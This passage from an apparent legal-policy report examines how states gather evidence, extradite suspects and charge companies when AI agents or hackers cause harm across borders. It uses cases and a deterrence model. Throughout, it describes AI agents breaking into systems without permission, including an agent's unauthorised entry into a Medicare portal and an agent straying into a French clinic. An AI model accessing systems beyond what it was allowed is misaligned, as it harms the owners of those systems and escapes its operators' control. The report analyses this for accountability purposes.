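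The agreement covers offences with a maximum penalty of at least three years in prison. Australia's offence of unauthorised modification qualifies, but unauthorised access, with its two-year maximum, does not. The agreement covers data that a company holds as a service provider to the public, but OpenAI held the Medicare agent's logs as a user because it was running the agent for itself. Above all, the CLOUD Act bars foreign governments from deliberately targeting Americans, people located in the United States, or companies incorporated there. Australian police could therefore use the agreement to investigate a foreign customer of OpenAI, but not OpenAI itself.

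#### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a judge or prosecutor in one EU country send an order directly to a service provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens life or critical infrastructure. A provider that ignores an order can face a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. Denmark does not take part, and authorities outside the EU, including Australia's, cannot use the system.

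Companies from outside the EU must comply if they offer covered services there. The French police investigating the break-in at the clinic could therefore demand the programmer's details from an American cloud host within days, wherever its servers were. It is less clear whether the Regulation covers a company that provides only an AI agent, because the rules concern services for communicating or storing data. American law lets providers give a foreign government a customer's name and payment details, but it protects content, which probably includes prompts. The EU and the United States began negotiating an agreement in 2019 to remove this conflict between their laws.

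#### The Second Additional Protocol

The Council of Europe opened a Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention for signature in May 2022. It would allow police to ask a company in another country directly for subscriber information, such as the name and address behind an account. It would also speed up government requests for subscriber and traffic data, and create an emergency procedure for obtaining stored data when someone's life or safety is at risk.

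The Protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe (2026) reported 52 signatures and two ratifications by January, and Costa Rica and Hungary had also ratified by the June meeting. The committee had already approved standard forms for using the new tools, but it was still urging members to ratify so that the tools could become available.

The direct requests could help most when the operator is unknown, because an account name would let investigators aim the slower, formal request at the right person. The emergency procedure would seldom help, because few agent intrusions threaten anyone's life.

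| Route | Who can use it | What it can produce | Typical speed | OpenAI's own Medicare logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Australia and most other states | Any records a court in the other country can order | About ten months in 2013 | Yes |
| Contact network | Parties to the Budapest Convention | Preservation of data, advice | Hours or days | Preservation only |
| Australia–US agreement | Australian and American authorities | Customers' data | Set by each order | No |
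| e-Evidence Regulation | EU states except Denmark | Customers' data | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | No |
| Second Additional Protocol | States that ratify, once it is in force | Mainly subscriber and traffic data | Weeks | No |

The company can also hand over evidence voluntarily. OpenAI was free to give Services Australia the records of its own agent, and it offered some. Voluntary disclosure would save police months, but the company would choose what to send. A prosecutor would still want a formal request to obtain anything the company left out, particularly the staff messages.

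### Acting alone: the Gorshkov search

If the other state will not help, police may try to collect the data themselves. The FBI did so in November 2000 in the case against Aleksey Ivanov and his associate Vasiliy Gorshkov. Agents posing as a Seattle security company invited the two men to a job interview, and Gorshkov used one of the company's laptops to log in to his computers in Russia. A program on the laptop recorded his password. After arresting the men, the agents used the password to log in to the Russian computers from Seattle and copy a large amount of data. They obtained a warrant after copying the data but before reading it.

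In *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), Gorshkov asked a federal judge in Seattle to exclude the evidence, and the judge refused. He held that the Fourth Amendment, the American constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, did not cover a non-resident foreigner's property in Russia. He also accepted that the agents had reason to hurry, since an accomplice could have deleted the data. Gorshkov argued that the agents had broken Russian law, but the judge held that Russian law did not apply to them. A jury convicted Gorshkov, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

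The Russian government disagreed with the American court about Russian law. In 2002 the FSB, Russia's security service, opened a criminal case for illegal access against Michael Schuler, one of the FBI agents. The American court's decision on whether to admit the evidence could not make the search lawful in Russia.

The Budapest Convention, signed a year after the search, allows police to access data in another party's territory without that state's permission only if the data is public or someone with lawful authority to disclose it voluntarily consents. Gorshkov had not consented. Russia rejects even this limited rule and, according to Lawfare, complains that the treaty undermines a state's control over evidence on its own territory. The UN treaty has no equivalent rule, and its Article 5 denies states any right to exercise powers reserved for another state's authorities.

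The FBI's method also requires a password or a weakness in the target's defences. Police might find one on a careless operator's rented server, but they would struggle to at a large AI company. If Australian police broke into OpenAI's systems to copy the Medicare logs, they would probably be committing the offence they were investigating, and doing so in the United States, which would have helped them if asked.

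Investigators are more tempted to skip a formal request when they cannot tell which country to ask. Since December 2016, American judges have been able to approve remote searches of computers whose users have hidden their location. The officers may learn only afterwards that the computer they searched was in Russia or China. An AI agent working through hijacked computers would create the same problem with each one, and each computer's owner would be another victim.

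## Bringing an accused person to trial from another country

A criminal trial usually requires the accused to be present. American courts will not start a felony trial without the defendant, and Australian courts hardly ever do. France and Italy can try people in their absence, but the sentence has little effect until they are caught. If the accused is abroad and refuses to come, prosecutors normally have to request extradition.

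### From charge to handover

Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen whom Italy sent to the United States in April 2026, went through every stage of the process.

Prosecutors first bring charges in their own country, because a foreign court will want to see a warrant for a particular offence. American prosecutors accused Xu and another Chinese man, Zhang Yu, of stealing COVID-19 research from universities and of taking part in Hafnium, a hacking campaign that compromised thousands of Microsoft email servers. Officers of China's Ministry of State Security directed the work, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*. Prosecutors kept the nine-count indictment secret until after Xu's arrest, so he had no warning that travel was risky.

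The government then sends a formal request to the country where the person is. In the United States, the Justice Department's Criminal Division handles all incoming and outgoing requests, according to the department's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission*. In Australia, only the attorney-general can make or authorise one. If the person might leave, the requesting state can ask for an arrest first and send the papers later. Italian police arrested Xu at the United States' request on 3 July 2025, while he was on holiday in Milan. He denies any part in the hacking and says he is a victim of mistaken identity, The Record reports.

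A court in the requested state then holds a hearing. The judge checks that the police have the right person, that the treaty covers the offence and that no legal bar applies, but does not decide guilt. Some countries also require evidence. An American judge, for example, must find probable cause to believe that the person committed the offence.

If the court agrees, a minister usually makes the final decision and can weigh diplomatic considerations that a judge must ignore. An Italian court ruled in April that Xu could be extradited, and Giorgia Meloni's government then approved his surrender, according to Bloomberg's *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (2026). He left on 25 April, nearly ten months after his arrest. His lawyers told Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, that they learned of his departure only when they contacted the prison two days later.

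No verdict had been publicly reported by early December. Zhang is still free, and in October the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*).

Under the rule of specialty, the requesting state can generally try a surrendered person only for the offences named in the request, unless the surrendering state agrees to more. If prosecutors read an agent's logs after the handover and discovered a second break-in, they would have to get that state's agreement before trying the person for it.

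### When only one country has made it a crime

Dual criminality requires the conduct to be a crime in both the requesting and the requested state. Courts compare what the person did, not the names of the offences, so the rule rarely prevents the extradition of someone who deliberately uses AI to commit an ordinary crime. Fraud, for example, is a crime in both the United States and Britain. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over a $129 million fraud that used AI to impersonate company executives and British lawyers. One of them faces extradition from London, according to Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*.

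The rule that conduct must be a crime in both countries matters much more when the countries require different levels of fault. Suppose Australia made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for a manager to deploy an AI agent recklessly. A manager in San Francisco ignores warnings, and the agent breaks into a hospital's records in Perth. An American judge would ask whether the same facts would be a crime in the United States. The federal hacking offences require intentional access, so an extradition request that alleged only recklessness would fail, even if the manager admitted the allegations. Australia could allege that the manager intended the break-in, but it would need evidence of that intent.

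The answer would change if the agent had disabled the hospital's equipment and patients had died. Both countries punish recklessly causing death, so the judge could compare the manager's conduct with manslaughter without relying on the hacking statutes. Dual criminality therefore protects careless deployers best when the harm is to data or money.

The rule limited the extradition of Ian Norris, the British former head of the engineering company Morgan Crucible, whom the United States wanted for taking part in a price-fixing cartel. In 2008 the House of Lords held that price-fixing on its own had not been a crime in Britain at the time, so Britain could not extradite him on that charge. But American prosecutors had also accused him of obstructing their investigation, which was a crime in both countries. Britain extradited him for that in 2010, and a jury in Pennsylvania convicted him. Similarly,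 an AI executive who could not be extradited for reckless deployment could still be extradited for deleting logs to obstruct an investigation.

Treaties also set a minimum penalty. Under the treaty between Australia and the United States, the offence must be punishable by more than one year in prison in both countries. Australia's offence of unauthorised access is punishable by two years. The closest American federal offence usually carries at most one year, so it falls just short. American courts can also look at state law, and California punishes some unauthorised copying of data with up to three years. A request could still succeed, but lawyers would have grounds to contest it.

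European Union countries have partly dropped the dual criminality rule among themselves. Under the European arrest warrant, a judge in one member state can order the arrest of someone in another. The second state cannot check whether the act is also a crime under its own law if the offence is "computer-related crime" and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the first state. If France made reckless deployment of an agent a computer crime with a three-year maximum sentence, it could probably have a deployer in Spain arrested and handed over even if Spain had no such offence. France could not use the warrant for a deployer in Canada.

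### Other reasons to refuse

Russia and China forbid extraditing their own citizens, Brazil's constitution bars extraditing people born Brazilian, and France surrenders its citizens only to other EU countries. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia do extradite their own citizens. Whether a deployer can be extradited may therefore depend on where they live. Canada could extradite the programmer whose overnight agent broke into a French clinic, but France would refuse to extradite a French citizen in Lyon whose agent broke into a clinic in Montreal.

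Human-rights law can also block extradition. In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not send a murder suspect to Virginia, where he risked years on death row. Hacking does not carry the death penalty, so arguments in hacking cases have mostly concerned the accused person's health and the conditions in American prisons.

American prosecutors accused Gary McKinnon, a systems administrator in London, of breaking into 97 American military and NASA computers in 2001 and 2002. He lost his appeal against extradition in the House of Lords in 2008, then relied on a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome and evidence that he would probably kill himself if extradited. In October 2012 Theresa May, the home secretary, blocked his extradition on human-rights grounds. Two months later British prosecutors announced that they would not charge him in Britain,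 partly because most of the evidence and witnesses were in the United States.

Parliament then moved the decision on human rights from the home secretary to the courts and added a "forum bar", which has applied since October 2013. A judge can now refuse extradition if the accused did a substantial part of the alleged acts in the UK and sending them away would not be in the interests of justice. The judge has to consider factors including where most of the harm occurred, the victims' interests, where the evidence is, and the accused person's connections with the UK. A British prosecutor can prevent a refusal on this ground by certifying that the UK has decided not to prosecute for certain reasons, such as a lack of evidence.

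Lauri Love was the first hacking suspect to win on this ground. American prosecutors accused him of breaking into the computers of the Federal Reserve, the US Army, NASA and others in 2012 and 2013 from his home in Suffolk. A magistrate approved his extradition in 2016. In February 2018 the High Court overturned that decision, both under the forum bar and because his mental and physical illnesses would make extradition oppressive. The judges accepted that most of the harm was in America, but gave more weight to his need for his family's care. They also stressed that prosecutors could try him in Britain.

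A British deployer whose agent unintentionally entered an American server could use parts of Love's argument. The deployer would have acted entirely in Britain and, unlike Love, would not have chosen an American target. But a deployer without Love's health problems would be relying mainly on the harm being an accident, and judges tend to leave that question of guilt for the trial.

#### The duty to prosecute instead

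Under the Budapest Convention, a state that refuses extradition because the accused is its national, or because it thinks it has jurisdiction, must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks, and report the result to that state. The UN Convention against Cybercrime has a similar rule for nationals. In the example of the French programmer, Canada could therefore ask France to take the case, and could send France the clinic's evidence.

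This duty requires prosecutors to consider the case as seriously as a comparable domestic one, but not to bring charges. The Budapest rule does not apply when a state refuses extradition on health or human-rights grounds, so it did not entitle the United States to a British trial of McKinnon. Britain has not tried Love either. If a state refuses for lack of dual criminality, it has no case to submit to its prosecutors, because the conduct is not a crime there.

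Governments sometimes avoid these cases even when they could act. Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, notes that Swedish prosecutors declined to prosecute Russian military hackers because the hackers had been acting for the Russian government. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian agents with hacking equipment in a car next to the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The Dutch took the equipment and put the men, who had diplomatic passports, on a plane to Moscow. They were out of reach by the time the United States indicted them that October.

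### Arrests away from home

A person whose own government will not surrender them can still be arrested while traveling abroad. Roman Seleznev, the son of a Russian member of parliament, stole and sold card numbers from American businesses, causing losses that prosecutors put at $169 million. In July 2014, police in the Maldives detained him at the airport as he was about to fly home from a holiday. The Maldives had no extradition treaty with the United States, but the police handed him to American Secret Service agents, who flew him to Guam. Russia called it a kidnapping. A jury in Seattle convicted him in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 27 years. He went home in August 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange between Russia and Western countries.

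Seleznev asked the American court to dismiss the case because of how he had been brought to the United States, and the court refused. Since *Ker v. Illinois* (1886), American courts have generally been willing to try a defendant even if the government seized them abroad unlawfully. Australian courts are stricter. In *Moti v The Queen* (2011), the High Court of Australia permanently stopped a prosecution because Australian officials had helped the Solomon Islands deport the accused man, knowing that the deportation was unlawful. Australian police could accept a suspect whom another country had lawfully expelled, but a court could stop the prosecution if they helped with an expulsion that broke local law.

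The United States has obtained several more hacking suspects from abroad since 2025. Arghire (2026) reported in October, in *In Rare Move, Alleged Iranian State Hacker Extradited to US*, that Montenegro had sent it Amir Barati, an Iranian whom prosecutors accuse of hacking universities, companies and governments for the Mabna Institute. American prosecutors charged nine Iranians in 2018 over the institute's hacking. According to the Justice Department, Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian woman, arrived in 2025 to face charges over attacks on critical infrastructure that served Russian interests.

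Extraditions between friendly countries in ordinary criminal cases get less attention. In the latest, in November 2026, Ryan Roach, a Canadian, was extradited to the United States, accused of hijacking the computers of American universities to mine cryptocurrency (Kapko, 2026, *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree*). A freelancer in Canada who deployed an AI agent that caused harm in the United States would be in much the same position if prosecutors could show intent.

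### How many of the accused reach a court

*Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) counted American charges against hackers with links to foreign states. It found 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals up to May 2019. Police had arrested only 6% of them, or five or six people. The arrested people it identifies all worked with a government or sold to one, but none was a serving military or intelligence officer. They include Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, and Karim Baratov, a Canadian who helped hack Yahoo.

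The 6% figure includes 14 accused, out of 93, who were charged over online political influence rather than hacking. Leaving them out would raise the share by only a point or so. The figure also excludes ordinary criminals without state backing, who are often easier to catch. Of 39 American indictments for hacking since 2014, 25 were against such criminals, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019).

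The Justice Department generally publishes indictments when it thinks the defendants are unlikely to travel anywhere that would surrender them, as Adam Hickey, then a senior official there, confirmed in The Record's *How the Justice Department Is Stepping up Its Efforts To Indict* (2021). When an arrest looks possible, prosecutors keep the charges secret, as they did with Xu. A count of public charges is therefore bound to include many people whom nobody expected to catch. The true arrest rate for everyone charged with hacking from abroad must be higher than 6%, but nobody seems to have published it.

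Newer tallies include more charges but do not update the share of defendants in custody. The yearly figures in The Record's article add up to 102 defendants in 22 indictments of state-sponsored hackers from 2014 to 2020. That total may count some people twice, because Machtiger found two Russian officers who each appeared in more than one indictment. Machtiger counted only about 15 indictments of state-affiliated hackers by early 2021, compared with 155 suspected state operations that had affected American targets since 2005, although some indictments covered several operations.

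Recent cases suggest that little has changed for accused people who stay in their own country. American prosecutors charged ten people over the Chinese hacking company i-Soon in March 2025, and all ten were at large when the Justice Department announced the case. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, the United States has extradited and convicted only one Chinese intelligence officer on hacking charges (*U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy*, 2026). That officer is presumably Xu Yanjun, whom Belgium surrendered in 2018, but he was convicted of economic espionage and trying to steal trade secrets rather than hacking.

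If a deployer in a sheltering state had a 6% chance of being taken into custody, and each of the other four steps to a conviction still had an 80% chance of success, very roughly one case in forty would end in a conviction.

Anyone the United States has charged still risks arrest in more than 100 countries with which it has extradition treaties, as Hinck and Maurer (2019) point out in *What’s the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* They admit that it is hard to tell whether this changes anyone's behaviour, because few people have followed up on the defendants who stayed abroad.

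Official extradition figures cover all crimes, and hacking barely appears in them. Australia had 29 requests open with other countries in 2023–24, and four people were extradited to Australia, from the United States, Britain, Peru and Palau. They were accused of attempted murder, drug offences and offences against children, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis, an Australian law firm. These figures don't give a success rate, because a request can stay open for years and the total includes people nobody has found.

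Australia made nine new extradition requests in 2020–21 and received nine people, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Extradition and Mutual Assistance Requests*. Seven of the requests concerned child sex offences, according to the Blue Mountains Gazette's *Bulk of extradition for child sex offences*. Australia surrendered ten people that year, including four of its own citizens, which should help when it asks other governments to surrender theirs.

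A 2011 review by the retired judge Sir Scott Baker found that Britain had refused seven of the 130 extradition requests that the United States had made since 2004, while the United States had refused none of Britain's 54. So close allies refuse few of each other's requests. But these figures leave out requests that prosecutors never made because they expected to lose, and a request to extradite a careless AI deployer would probably be one of those.

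### Charging a company

Extradition applies to individuals, not companies. To bring a foreign company to trial, prosecutors file charges, deliver a summons ordering it to appear, and wait for it to send a lawyer. Until 2016, American rules also required them to mail the summons to an address in the United States, and foreign companies without one used this to argue that prosecutors had not served them properly. American prosecutors can now use any method that gives the company notice, such as delivery by the foreign government. A state can also request delivery through mutual legal assistance.

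If the company ignores the summons, courts in England and Canada can enter a plea of not guilty on its behalf and try it in its absence. American judges have less power to do this. Even after a conviction, the court can collect a fine only from property it can reach. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and that is still broadly true of fines, although treaties now allow countries to help each other confiscate the proceeds of crime.

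A company that the prosecuting state cannot punish can use the case to gather information. In 2018 American prosecutors charged three Russian companies and 13 people over interference in the 2016 election. One of the companies, Concord Management, hired American lawyers, pleaded not guilty and demanded to see the government's evidence. The Justice Department dropped the charges against Concord in March 2020, arguing that the company was using the case to gather sensitive information and that a court could not punish it because it had no presence in the country.

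BNP Paribas, by contrast, needed access to the dollar system far more than it needed the money. The French bank pleaded guilty in New York in 2014 to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. A large AI company that wants to sell to a country's businesses and government is much more like BNP Paribas than like Concord.

A local subsidiary is of limited help to prosecutors because it is a separate legal person. It isn't guilty of what its parent did unless its own staff took part, and a court can't normally take its money to pay the parent's fine. Police can, however, visit its office and request its records. A court could also seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary and any payments local customers owe the parent, because both are the parent's property.

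### An Australian charge over the Medicare portal

If Australia's federal prosecutors charged OpenAI, they would not need extradition. They would probably charge the company with unauthorised access, unauthorised modification or both, and rely on the corporate culture rule to prove fault. A foreign company that carries on business in Australia has to register there and name a local agent, who can accept a summons. If OpenAI trades through a subsidiary instead, Australia could ask American officials to serve the summons. The company would almost certainly appear in court, since it has Australian customers and announced a Sydney office in 2025.

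The fines would be small. Under the general formula in Australia's Crimes Act, the maximum fine for a company on the date of the breach was A$198,000 for each offence of unauthorised access and A$990,000 for each offence of unauthorised modification. A conviction could do more damage than the fine, particularly to a company that hopes to win government contracts.

Charging an executive would be much harder. The corporate culture rule attributes fault only to companies, so prosecutors would have to prove what the executive knew and intended. They would need evidence such as a message showing that the executive knew the agent was getting into systems without permission and let it continue. To convict someone of aiding the offence, they would have to prove that the person meant to help commit an offence of that type, and poor supervision does not show that intent.

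Those gaps would also defeat an extradition request. An American judge would require probable cause against the named person, and the public evidence falls far short of that. Even with enough evidence, Australia would have to show that the offence meets the treaty's minimum penalty, and the secretary of state could still refuse after a judge had approved. American law allows the surrender of US citizens, so nationality alone would not block the request.

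If the United States refused because it claimed jurisdiction itself, Australia could ask the Justice Department under the Budapest Convention to consider prosecuting the case. The department would then apply the charging policy that already makes such a prosecution unlikely.

Australia might not need the United States to extradite an executive who travels abroad. Australian police with a warrant could arrest the executive at Sydney airport, and the United States would have no veto. A third country might also arrest the executive and hold its own extradition hearing, as Italy did with Xu. An executive who knew about the warrant would presumably avoid Australia and countries likely to help it. Prosecutors could not use OpenAI's October apology to the parliamentary committee to prove guilt in court, because parliamentary privilege bars them from using a witness's evidence to the committee that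 way.

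## How often cybercrime is punished and whether punishment deters

Governments rarely arrest hackers who stay abroad, and they convict few of those at home. In England and Wales, courts convict perhaps one person for every several thousand incidents. Whether such an unlikely punishment deters someone depends on who is deciding and what they want. A criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank hopes to profit from the crime, whereas a company whose agent breaks into a system unprompted gains nothing from the break-in and has only saved the cost of preventing it.

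### Convictions in England and Wales

England and Wales have unusually good figures on hacking because the official crime survey asks people about crimes they experienced, including those they didn't report to the police. The October 2026 edition of the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* estimates that there were 817,000 incidents of computer misuse (mainly hacking and viruses) in the year to June. That was 23% more than a year earlier, but 54% fewer than in the year to March 2017.

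Convictions are harder to count. In December 2025 an MP asked the Ministry of Justice how many cybercriminals had been convicted in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its reply, which Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces, the ministry gave no number and only referred to its published statistics. For 2020, *UK Computer Misuse Act convictions declined last year despite pandemic explosion* (2021) reports 45 prosecutions under the Act, of which 5% ended in a not-guilty verdict, leaving about 43 convictions. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) gives 45 convictions for 2018, nine of which led to custody.

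Ellie Reeves, the solicitor general, told Parliament in October 2025 that 197 offences under the Act had reached a first hearing in the magistrates' court in the year to March 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). This more recent figure counts charges instead of people, and one defendant may face several. The Crown Prosecution Service has no data on how those charges ended.

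For the same twelve months, the Office for National Statistics estimated 692,000 incidents. The conviction rate was probably between about one in 16,000 incidents, which assumes convictions stayed at their 2020 level, and about one in 3,500, which assumes all 197 charges ended in conviction.

A stranger attacking from abroad has even less to fear than that, because many of the people British courts convict are insiders. Alice Hutchings, who directs the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, maintains a database of British cases compiled from news reports and police announcements. She found in *Police behaving badly* that police officers and staff were the defendants in 56% of cybercrime cases that finished in the first half of 2024. Most cases of this kind involve someone looking people up in a police database without a proper reason. Williamson (2025) used the same database in *Police 100 Times More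 Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted* to calculate that police officers and staff made up 42% of convictions in all of 2024.

Police forces may publicise insider cases more than other cases, which would inflate the share. But insiders are plausibly the easiest offenders to convict, since they use their own logins and work for the victim. If the 42% share is about right, the conviction rate for outside hackers is a little over half the overall rate.

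### Complaints and prosecutions in the United States

American figures on cybercrime usually come from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Federal prosecutors charge at most a few hundred people a year with computer fraud. If they charged 200, there would be about one defendant for every 5,000 complaints.

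But most complaints don't involve breaking into computers. Banner Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026) reports that about 453,000 were about online fraud, and IC3 lists investment scams as the costliest category, at $8.6 billion. Security Point Break (2026) reproduces the FBI's breakdown of a much smaller group that it calls cyber threats. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, made up 39% of this group, and data breaches made up 36%. There were just over 3,600 ransomware complaints, so the whole group must have contained about 9,200.

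Against those 9,200 complaints, the same 200 defendants would be one for every 46, which makes the apparent rate more than a hundred times higher. But 9,200 is too low, because the FBI counts breaches of personal data separately and hackers cause many of them. All these figures also leave out victims who never complained, and CyberScoop points out that nobody knows how many there are.

The best-known American estimate of how often cybercrime leads to arrest comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by Mieke Eoyang and colleagues at Third Way, a Washington think tank. They found that arrests amounted to about 0.3% of the incidents victims reported to the FBI. After allowing for unreported incidents, they thought the rate might be nearer 0.05%. They noted that American police were clearing about 18% of property crimes. Politicians and journalists still repeat the Third Way figures, which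 are eight years old and describe a period before AI agents could hack.

### Why these ratios mislead

A hacker's chance of being convicted can be much higher than the conviction rate per incident, because one hacker may carry out many attacks. Suppose 1,000 hackers carry out 700,000 attacks in a year, and courts convict 43 of the hackers. That is about one conviction for every 16,000 attacks, but each hacker has a 4.3% chance of conviction that year and, at the same yearly rate, about a 36% chance over ten years. Nobody can do this calculation properly for real hackers, because nobody knows how many there are. The conviction rate per incident could be the same whether a few criminals carried out many attacks each or many criminals carried out a few each.

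Serious cases also get far more attention than ordinary ones. In 2026 British prosecutors secured the convictions of two men, Flowers and Jubair, over the attack on Transport for London, which runs the capital's public transport. The Crown Prosecution Service believes they are the first hackers it has successfully prosecuted for the serious offence Parliament added in 2015. Investigators linked Flowers to a remote server used to launch the attack, and colleagues overseas supplied the evidence against Jubair. Police will not make that effort for a hacked email account, although the crime survey counts that as an incident too.

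The survey does not count the attack on Transport for London. According to the Office for National Statistics, it covers only crimes against people living in ordinary households, not businesses or public bodies. The prosecution therefore adds to the number of convictions but not to the number of incidents. The survey would also miss a foreign AI agent's break-in to a British hospital's server. A separate government survey in 2025–26 found that 19% of businesses had been victims of cybercrime in the past year.

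Prosecutors can also charge hackers with fraud or blackmail, so convictions under the Computer Misuse Act understate how many hackers the courts punish. In 2021 the Ministry of Justice said its court data did not separately identify offences involving ransomware, malware or phishing (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2021).

Prosecution rates look much higher when they are based on police records. ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* compared 57 prosecutions with 17,600 recorded offences, or about one in 300. But victims report only about one computer misuse offence in 14 to the authorities, according to Turner in *ONS*. Newer ratios will be hard to produce for a while because the police have temporarily stopped supplying the data while they change their reporting system.

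Fraud and computer misuse offences in England and Wales rose by 88% in five years, while staffing in the police teams that handle them rose by 31%, according to the law firm Forbes Solicitors. IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026) reports the firm's estimate that each full-time staff member had an average of 448 offences to handle.

### The expected penalty for four deployers

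The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a rational offender compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For an AI agent's act abroad, the operator's expected penalty is the sentence multiplied by the chance that investigators identify the operator and the chance that each step of the prosecution succeeds.

The table applies this to the four kinds of deployer. One column combines three chances because they are assumed to be the same for all four: an 80% chance that an offence covers the conduct and applies abroad, an 80% chance that the evidence arrives, and a 90% chance of conviction at trial. The 90% is based on The Register's finding that nearly 90% of British hacking prosecutions in 2018 succeeded.

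| Deployer | Identified | Fault provable | Accused in court | Offence, evidence and trial | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known company whose agent strays, as at the Medicare portal | 50% | 5% | 95% | 58% | A$990,000 fine | About A$13,500 |
| Canadian freelancer whose agent strays into a French clinic | 20% | 10% | 80% | 58% | 1 year in prison | About 3 days |
| Hacker in a sheltering state who orders an attack | 20% | 90% | 6% | 58% | 3 years in prison | About 7 days |
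| Hacker who hides their identity and orders an attack | 1% | 90% | 50% | 58% | 3 years in prison | About 3 days |

The fine is Australia's maximum for one offence of unauthorised modification. The 6% arrest rate is Hinck and Maurer's figure for hackers with links to foreign states. The three-year sentence is the one Vasiliy Gorshkov received in Seattle. The other numbers are guesses, and readers can substitute their own. A court would rarely impose the maximum fine, so the company's figure is probably too high.

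Only large errors in the guesses would change the overall conclusion. If the freelancer had told the agent to rob the clinic, the chance of proving fault might rise from 10% to 90% and the sentence to three years, making the expected penalty about three months. For a hacker in a sheltering state who gave the same order, it would be about a week. Nearly all of that difference comes from the chance of getting the accused to court.

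The company's expected fine is low mainly because fault is hard to prove and the fine itself is small. If an offence of failing to prevent harm raised the chance of proving fault from 5% to 50%, the expected fine would rise to about A$135,000, which a large AI company would still hardly notice. If the maximum fine were also raised to A$50 million, the expected fine would be about A$6.8 million, which might get the board's attention.

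### Whether hackers respond to the threat

People do not respond equally to longer sentences and a higher chance of arrest, although in this calculation doubling either has the same effect. Hutchings told Williamson that cybercriminals ignore severe punishments because "they just don't believe they're going to get caught". This judgement, based on years of studying offenders, agrees with the best evidence on ordinary crime.

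In his 2013 review of the evidence, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more consistently than the severity of the punishment. Two of the studies he covered illustrate this. After the 1994 bombing of a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, police guarded the city's Jewish and Muslim institutions, and car theft on the guarded blocks fell by about 75%. The guards very probably caused the fall, because police had chosen the blocks in response to the bombing rather than to car theft. In Florida, penalties rose sharply when young offenders turned 18 and courts began to punish them as adults, but researchers found that offending fell by only about 2%.

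The police guards reduced theft on the blocks where thieves could see them, but not noticeably even a block or two away. Governments can't post guards where hackers would see them, so they have to make hackers feel watched in other ways. Joining a treaty is one of the few methods whose effect researchers have measured.

In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017), Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Some of those countries brought the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, into force during that period, and the researchers compared the change in attacks on them with the change elsewhere. Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. It had no such effect in countries that had entered reservations about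 international cooperation, which suggests that attackers were responding to the risk of a foreign investigation and not just to a new statute.

Some of the attacks moved to countries that had not joined, so the worldwide reduction was smaller than 11.8%. Governments also choose when to join, and one that takes cybercrime seriously enough to join may also be improving its defences. The method of comparison reduces this problem but can't remove it. The result is still evidence that cooperation between states deters some people who deliberately attack across borders.

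Police have also gone after "booters", websites that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used a statistical model and five years of attack records to test whether attacks fell below their expected level after each police action. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter led to a short dip. In December 2018 the FBI seized a group of booter sites and arrested some of the people behind them, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Britain's National Crime Agency tried a much cheaper approach, buying search advertisements that told would-be customers the attacks were illegal. During the campaign, attacks stopped growing in Britain but kept rising elsewhere.

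*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) examines a larger international operation that began in December 2022. The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most. Around half the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. A second wave had almost no effect on the number of attacks, although chat messages showed that customers had begun to worry about their safety and some operators had given up.

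These studies are about a market with many casual customers, often teenagers, who can be frightened off. A service that rents out hacking agents to amateurs would closely resemble that market, so police who closed one could expect activity to fall sharply, then recover within weeks. The evidence applies much less to professional gangs or state hackers, who do not depend on a public website.

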